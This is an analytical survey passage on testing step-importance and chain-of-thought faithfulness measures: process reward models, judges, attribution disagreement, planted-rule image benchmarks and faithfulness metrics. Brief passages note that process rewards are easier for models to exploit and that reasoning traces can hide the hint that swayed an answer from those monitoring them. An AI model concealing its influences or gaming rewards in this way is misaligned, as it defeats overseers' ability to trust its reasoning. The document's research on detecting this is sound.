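Developers already use process reward models, which are trained to grade individual reasoning steps, when training other models. A process reward adds up these grades, while an outcome reward depends only on the final answer. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), process rewards give denser feedback but are harder to collect and easier for a model to exploit.

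Many of these grades measure correctness. In PRM800K, a widely used dataset with 800,000 labels, people marked each step as incorrect, neutral, or correct and helpful. A reader can check correctness from the text, at least in principle, but correctness is different from importance. The computation in the invented trace is correct, yet its advantage is only 0.02. If the model had made a mistake there and always corrected it in the next line, the step would be incorrect and its advantage would still be close to zero.

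It is easy to confuse a step's label with its effect on the answer. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) built a test of judges from PRM800K solutions in which every step had the top label, and cites *Thought Anchors* as showing that such steps have an outsized effect on the answer. But *Thought Anchors* didn't use these labels, and it found fairly low counterfactual importance for computations, many of which would presumably get the top label.

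Their results do show how well judges assess correctness. They replaced one step in each of 450 solutions with an illogical one, and three language models recognised it 83 to 95% of the time when asked about that step. The models also rejected 10 to 30% of the original, correct steps. Given the whole solution, they found the exact position of the bad step only 56 to 68% of the time, and they reported errors in 40 to 55% of error-free solutions. Judges also scored incomplete reasoning too generously, giving it an average of about 3 out of 4 for completeness even with 70% of the middle steps deleted.

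Process reward models have similar faults. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that these models often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps, partly because most steps in their training data are labelled correct. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested three process reward models and another grading model on flawed solutions. They graded 70 to 94% of the solutions correctly when the final answer was also wrong, but only 42 to 68% when it was right. Accuracy fell to 18 to 49% when reasoning was missing. Judges therefore seem to assess correctness better than importance, though the figures for the two aren't directly comparable, because consequential steps are much rarer than the planted errors.

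*Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that process rewards should measure progress, defined as an advantage, instead of mainly measuring correctness, because a model may need to write trivial or repetitive steps on the way to an answer. The paper recommends estimating this advantage with rollouts from a second model. That may be sensible for training, but the estimate no longer describes how much each step mattered for the answer of the model that wrote the trace.

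Du and colleagues' results suggest that such rewards are hard to predict from text. The relevant advantage for training is the one for reaching the correct answer, and their critics predicted it even less well, with an area of 0.03 to 0.09 and a ceiling of 0.60. The labels may also be poor. Du and colleagues point out that Math-Shepherd, an earlier method for labelling steps automatically, used only eight rollouts per step, and these came from a different model. With eight rollouts at each point, the standard error of an advantage can be as high as 0.25. *VinePPO* (2024) estimates the value of each partial trace with new rollouts during training instead of predicting it from text. These rollouts replace a learned value network that made biased predictions.

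Grades that are wrong about many individual steps can still be useful in training, where they only need to be right on average over many traces. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the grades so that a fluent but wrong solution can't get a high reward from its steps alone. It concludes that process rewards work best as relative signals, constrained by whether the final answer is correct.

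Someone debugging a single trace can't rely on averages. If the answer is wrong, they could use a trained critic to choose where to run rollouts, since more than half of the steps it ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential. But such a short list would contain fewer than a fifth of all the consequential steps. If the answer is correct, most of the steps on the list would be false alarms.

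## Testing importance scores against known answers

Du and colleagues used rollouts as the standard for grading judges and critics. The rollout scores themselves have no such standard, and neither do most saliency maps, because nobody knows the true importance of a reasoning step or a pixel. So researchers usually compare one method with another, or with what a person would expect. To do better, they have to build cases in which they know the right answer in advance.

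### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan under one method and against refusing it under another. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods weren't comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

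Krishna and colleagues then measured how well six methods agreed: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and KernelSHAP. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. One network predicted the risk of reoffending from seven features of a defendant. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features were negatively correlated for several defendants. On news articles, two methods usually put the same word at the same rank in fewer than 10% of the top 11 places.

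The overlap between two methods' top features looked somewhat better for the defendants, but it should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. With seven features, two random rankings share 71% of their top five on average, and never less than 60%.

Agreement also depended on what the methods scored. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which score patches, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

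If two methods disagree, at least one is wrong or they measure different things. The correlations of about 0.2 between step scores in *Thought Anchors* could have either explanation.

### A score and the question it can't answer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that many attributions can't answer one common question, namely how the output would respond if a feature changed a little. Their main theorem has three conditions:

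- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output at the baseline. It is also linear, which means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the family of Shapley methods that includes KernelSHAP, satisfy both.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the small range of values that the user is asking about. A black image usually does.
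- The model could be any member of a fairly rich class, which includes functions that behave in either of the two ways the user wants to tell apart and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough.

Suppose the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls with the feature, and decides from the attribution alone. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a fall when there is one, and specificity is the chance of not reporting a fall when the output rises, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem says that

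$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

and a coin toss already achieves equality.

The reason is easy to see with one feature. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and take two models that both output 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the input, one rising near the input and the other falling. Completeness requires the feature's score to be 0.5 for both. We can also give the feature any other score by changing a model only near the baseline, which leaves its behaviour near the input the same. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because the counterexample can be a model that depends on only one of them.

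This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on trained networks. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well each method predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

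The remedy they suggest is to state the question exactly and then run the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. If the output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in a feature, then $n$ evaluations detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$ with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n .$$

For $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five evaluations give a 92% chance of detection. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially when several features may change together. With ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 evaluations to exceed 90%.

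The theorem doesn't apply directly to steps that are either present or deleted, because it requires inputs that can take more than a few values. But advantage, which is also complete, has a similar ambiguity. The plan in the first section's invented trace has an advantage of 0.50 because it raises the chance of reaching 400 from 40% to 90%. That 40% could mean that every plan the model might have written works about 40% of the time, or that some plans nearly always work and others never do. The advantage is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to predict what would have happened with a particular alternative plan. Rollouts from that alternative can be used for this, because they evaluate the model repeatedly from that plan. They are therefore the closest thing in this field to the direct approach that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, provided that the question is what the model would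 have done from that point.

### Planted rules in images

Another approach is to decide what a model should rely on and train it to do so. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, did this with a framework called SMERF. Each image is a black 64-by-64-pixel square with up to three white objects at random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. The researchers choose the rule that determines the labels. Under one simple rule, the label is 1 if the large box is present. A more complex rule requires both boxes. Under a third, if the small box is present, the label depends on whether the large box is too; otherwise it depends on the letter.

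A network trained on these images could still have learned something other than the rule, so Kim and colleagues tested it on new images of every combination of objects that the rule covers. Some combinations differ in only one object, so near-perfect accuracy on all of them shows which objects change the prediction. Kim and colleagues counted a heatmap as a success if it put more than half of its total score on those objects.

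They tested ten leading saliency methods under two simple and five complex rules. Most did reasonably well on average under the simple rules, but the gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. The gradient had passed both the randomisation tests and the input invariance test described earlier, so passing those didn't mean it would find the right object. Every method did worse under the complex rules. Integrated gradients and a few others only just reached the threshold on average, and heatmaps for different rules were hard to tell apart because nearly every object lit up.

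Irrelevant objects received some of the score even under simple rules, and the results were worse when the backgrounds were photographs of baseball stadiums. Kim and colleagues suggest treating a method's result on these images as a rough upper bound on how well it will do on harder, more realistic ones.

Planting a rule doesn't fully determine the correct heatmap. Under the conditional rule, when the small box is missing, the answer key marks only the letter as relevant. But the network uses the letter *because* the box is missing, and the key can't mark an absent object. Scores for reasoning steps likewise can't account for sentences that the model didn't write.

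### Grading the tests themselves

Most researchers don't have planted rules, so they rely on faithfulness metrics, such as the deletion curves described earlier. But these metrics need checking too. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares several on tabular data and finds that they disagree. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example with four sets of word scores for a sentence from a film review, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". One metric ranked LIME's scores first, and another ranked them last.

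They propose to grade a metric by its diagnosticity, the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations. If $u \succ v$ means that $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that metric $F$ says so, then

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v).$$

This definition requires pairs in which the better explanation is known. Chan and colleagues paired word scores from a real attribution method with random scores, and assumed that the real ones were more faithful. They made 8,000 pairs for each of three text datasets and two kinds of classifier. For BERT, the best metric on average was the fall in the predicted probability after deleting the top-ranked words, with a diagnosticity of 76.7%. The fall in probability after keeping only those words had a diagnosticity of 73.6%. A metric based only on whether deleting the single top word changes the predicted class had a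 diagnosticity of 8.1%.

The last figure makes the metric look worse than it is, because Chan and colleagues count a tie as a failure. The metric usually gives both explanations the same score, since deleting one word rarely changes the class. If a tie counted as half a success, the result would be between 50 and 54%, assuming the metric prefers the random scores no more often than the real ones. That would make the metric almost uninformative, but not misleading.

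A bigger worry is the assumption that the real attribution in each pair is better than the random one. Chan and colleagues prove that if this holds with a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the measured diagnosticity is off by less than $\varepsilon$, and they presume that $\varepsilon$ is small. It may not be, since three basic saliency methods did worse than random removal of pixels in Hooker and colleagues' benchmark. One of the real methods in the pairs also scores a word by deleting it, which gives the deletion metric an advantage much like AttriCoT's in its own test. And telling a real attribution from random numbers is easier than choosing between two real ones.

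### Same answer, different reasons

Random words can't serve as a bad chain of thought the way random scores can serve as a bad heatmap, because any reader would reject the words. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) therefore made two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. One version treats Rihanna as a researcher, and the other treats her as a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer. The explanation "she is a researcher" is then faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second, though equally fluent in both cases.

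In the main experiments, the researchers changed what a model treated as true by adding a statement to its prompt, and wrote the explanations to match. They tested two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on four tasks. FactCheck asks yes-or-no questions like the one about Rihanna. In Analogy, the model completes prompts such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to", which it could do by matching capitals to their countries or just cities to their countries. Object Counting asks how many items in a list belong to a category, after an edit that moves items in and out of the category without changing the total. Multi-hop has 200 questions that take several steps of reasoning.

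Four of the metrics use Lanham and colleagues' edits to the reasoning: cutting it short to force an early answer, replacing it with filler tokens (the rows of dots), inserting a mistake and paraphrasing it. Zaman and Srivastava measured how far the model's score for its original answer fell, rather than only whether the answer changed. They also tested CC-SHAP, which uses Shapley values to check whether the same input words contributed to the explanation and to the answer. The table gives each metric's diagnosticity, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

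| Metric | FactCheck, Qwen | FactCheck, Gemma | Analogy, Qwen | Analogy, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma | Multi-hop, Qwen | Multi-hop, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answer | 0.756 | 0.838 | 0.534 | 0.859 | 0.566 | 0.724 | 0.468 | 0.435 |
| Filler tokens | 0.828 | 0.893 | 0.561 | 0.810 | 0.630 | 0.843 | 0.682 | 0.585 |
| Inserted mistake | 0.534 | 0.427 | 0.590 | 0.639 | 0.614 | 0.579 | 0.542 | 0.402 |
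| Paraphrase | 0.556 | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.430 | 0.425 | 0.385 | 0.448 | 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.318 | 0.939 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.488 |

The filler-token method did best overall and was significantly better than guessing on every task with both models. The methods that insert mistakes or paraphrase often scored close to 0.5 or below it.

The success of filler tokens may have little to do with the dots. Let $z(e)$ be the model's score for its answer after explanation $e$, and $z_0$ its score after the dots. The metric is $z(e) - z_0$. When it compares a faithful explanation $u$ with an unfaithful one $v$ for the same model and question, $z_0$ cancels:

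$$z(u) - z_0 > z(v) - z_0 \iff z(u) > z(v).$$

The metric then only measures which explanation makes the model more confident. The cancellation is exact if the same short string replaces every explanation, but the original version uses more dots for a longer text, so $z_0$ can vary slightly. Zaman and Srivastava found that the short string improved the metric on three tasks and made no difference on the fourth, as expected if the dots only added noise. A model told that Rihanna is a researcher will probably be more confident after reading an explanation that agrees. This helps spot a mismatch, but it doesn't show which part of an explanation the answer depended on.

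The answer key is also uncertain for one task, Analogy. If an edit worked, the faithful explanation should usually be more probable under the edited model than the unfaithful one. This was true for nearly all the FactCheck pairs but for fewer than half of the Analogy pairs, perhaps because a sentence in the prompt isn't enough to override a fact such as Paris being the capital of France. The very high and very low scores for Analogy are therefore weak evidence about the metrics. When Zaman and Srivastava edited Qwen's weights instead of its prompt, the metrics' scores changed significantly only on FactCheck, where the weight edits worked badly.

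One result seems more general. When they recorded only whether the answer changed, the metrics mostly fell to about 0.5. With Qwen, for example, the filler-token metric fell from 0.828 to 0.500 on FactCheck. Chan and colleagues' result for deleting the top word is consistent with this, so a step score based on changes in probability will probably be more informative than one based only on whether the answer changes.

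### Labels from expert readers

In the experiments with edited models, the researchers wrote most of the explanations. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses traces that models wrote themselves. The traces came from four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and covered logic, mathematics, biology and questions that invite misconceptions. Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled each trace as faithful or unfaithful, looking for signs that the model had justified an answer it already had and for breaks in the chain of reasoning. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step.

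The experts' final labels had a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.81 to 0.97, after they had discussed the cases they disagreed on or were unsure about and dropped any they couldn't resolve. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often two people would reach the same label independently.

Shen and colleagues then tested eleven ways of detecting unfaithful traces. Averaged over the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the F1 score was 62 for a language-model judge that assessed the whole trace, 45 for inserting mistakes, 41 for early answering and 36 for removing steps. Random guessing scored 32. Taken at face value, these scores mean that reading a trace is a better way to detect unfaithfulness than intervening on it.

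However, the experts assigned these labels by reading the model's text. Jacovi and Goldberg warned that human judgement can't serve as evidence of faithfulness, and a judge that looks for skipped steps will naturally agree with experts who looked for skipped steps. The experts couldn't have known whether a model skipped a step in its text but did the calculation internally, or wrote a flawless derivation that it never used. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their labels rest on observable signals, and leave checking whether these match the model's actual decision process to future work.

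The labels are also related to whether the answer was right. The experts called 52% of the traces with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with correct answers. Flagging every wrong answer, without knowing anything about the model's reasoning, would give an F1 score of 52 over the whole dataset, and flagging every trace would give 49. Both scores are higher than the averages for the three edit tests above, so those low averages are hard to interpret. Part of the judges' success may also come from noticing mistakes.

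Faithfulness metrics have correlated with accuracy before. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated Lanham and colleagues' comparison of models of different sizes with three other families of models. After they normalised the metric, it correlated strongly with accuracy ($R^2$ = 0.74), so about three quarters of the variation in the scores could be predicted from how often the models were right.

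### Answers that reveal the computation

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, avoid relying on readers. They designed the tasks in their benchmark, BonaFide, so that a model's output shows which intermediate computation must have taken place. In an invented example, a prompt contains two price lists and asks for the total cost of an order, which is 84 by the first list and 91 by the second. If the model answers 91 but writes in its trace that it used the first list, the trace is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds.

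Labels of this kind are better founded than the experts' labels, but they exist only for tasks where the answer reveals how the model computed it. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) criticises both BonaFide and FaithCoT-Bench for tying what counts as faithful to particular tasks and constructions, which means that results may not generalise to other tasks or models.

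Such a benchmark tests whether steps are faithful, which is different from whether they are important, so it doesn't test importance scores. A step is faithful if it correctly describes what the model did, and important if it affected the answer. In the price list example, the model might write "I'll use the first list" and then take every price from the second. That sentence is unfaithful and probably has no effect on the answer. But a false reason can change the rest of the trace, and it is then both unfaithful and important. A correct check of a finished sum can be faithful and have no effect.

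A benchmark that labels single steps as faithful or unfaithful could test whether an importance score detects unfaithful steps, a use that rests on the theory that a step with no effect must be for show. A poor result wouldn't show that the score measures influence badly, because even a perfect importance score would do little better than guessing if faithful and unfaithful steps were about equally influential.

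### What counts as a faithful trace

Researchers also disagree about what a trace has to contain to be faithful. In *CoT Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) accept that chains of thought help people check and debug a model's work, but object that a chain of thought doesn't explain why a model chose a particular line of reasoning or how the underlying mechanism works. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built chains of thought into their models or datasets also treated them as a way to interpret the model.

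Some of the evidence that traces are unfaithful comes from tests that add a hint to the prompt. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a reply by Zaman and Srivastava, describes one. The experimenter records a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then asks again with a sentence before the question saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a different, randomly chosen option. The experimenter counts only the cases where the model switches to the professor's answer, and labels the new trace unfaithful if another language model judges that it doesn't mention the hint.

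Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and they report that many of the traces this test flags count as faithful on other metrics. This is plausible because the hint test detects an omission, while an edit test checks whether the answer depends on what the model did write. In Macar and colleagues' experiment with copied traces, text that never mentioned the hint still pushed the model towards the hinted answer when the hint was gone, which shows that a trace can influence the answer while concealing where that influence came from.

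If another metric clears a trace as faithful, that is weak evidence on its own, given how poorly those metrics do on known answers. Suppose three metrics each wrongly clear 40% of unfaithful traces, and their errors are independent. At least one of them would then clear 78% of the unfaithful traces. Someone monitoring an AI agent may also care more about what a trace omits than about whether its sentences had an effect, because a trace that leaves out the reason for a decision is a problem even if every sentence in it had an effect.

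The same disagreement can affect a test of metrics. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tests several metrics against a known ordering of two models, based on labels of what their traces put into words. One metric measures how far a model's predictions shift when the chain of thought is removed. It clearly separated the two models but ranked them in the wrong order, because the supposedly more faithful one shifted less. The paper concludes that the metric is biased and can't be relied on alone. That may be right, but a model could also be more open about what influenced it while depending less on its written reasoning. The metric would then be measuring dependence correctly, and the ordering would be the wrong standard for it.

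### A known answer for importance

None of these benchmarks contains reasoning steps of known importance, but it should be possible to make some by training a small language model to write traces according to a random procedure. In the first line of each trace, the model picks a letter from A to D with equal probability. The provisional answer is 1 if the letter is A and 0 otherwise. After some lines of commentary, a final line reverses the provisional answer one time in ten.

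Before the first line, the chance of a final answer of 1 is

$$0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.30 .$$

The chance is 0.90 once the model has written A, and it rises to 1 if the later line leaves the answer unchanged. The true advantages are therefore 0.60 for the letter, 0.10 for the later line and 0 for the commentary. The letter has a resampling importance of 1.03 and a counterfactual importance of 1.76, which compares A only with the other three letters. An experimenter would first have to check that the model had learned these probabilities, as Kim and colleagues checked their networks on every combination of objects.

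Researchers could use such a model to measure how many rollouts a score needs and how often the commentary gets a high score by chance. They could also test probes, judges and attention scores against exact values instead of noisy estimates. Stating the letter twice would add redundancy, which should make leave-one-out fail predictably. As with the black images, good results would probably overstate how well a method works on longer, messier traces, but a method that failed here would be hard to trust on a real one.
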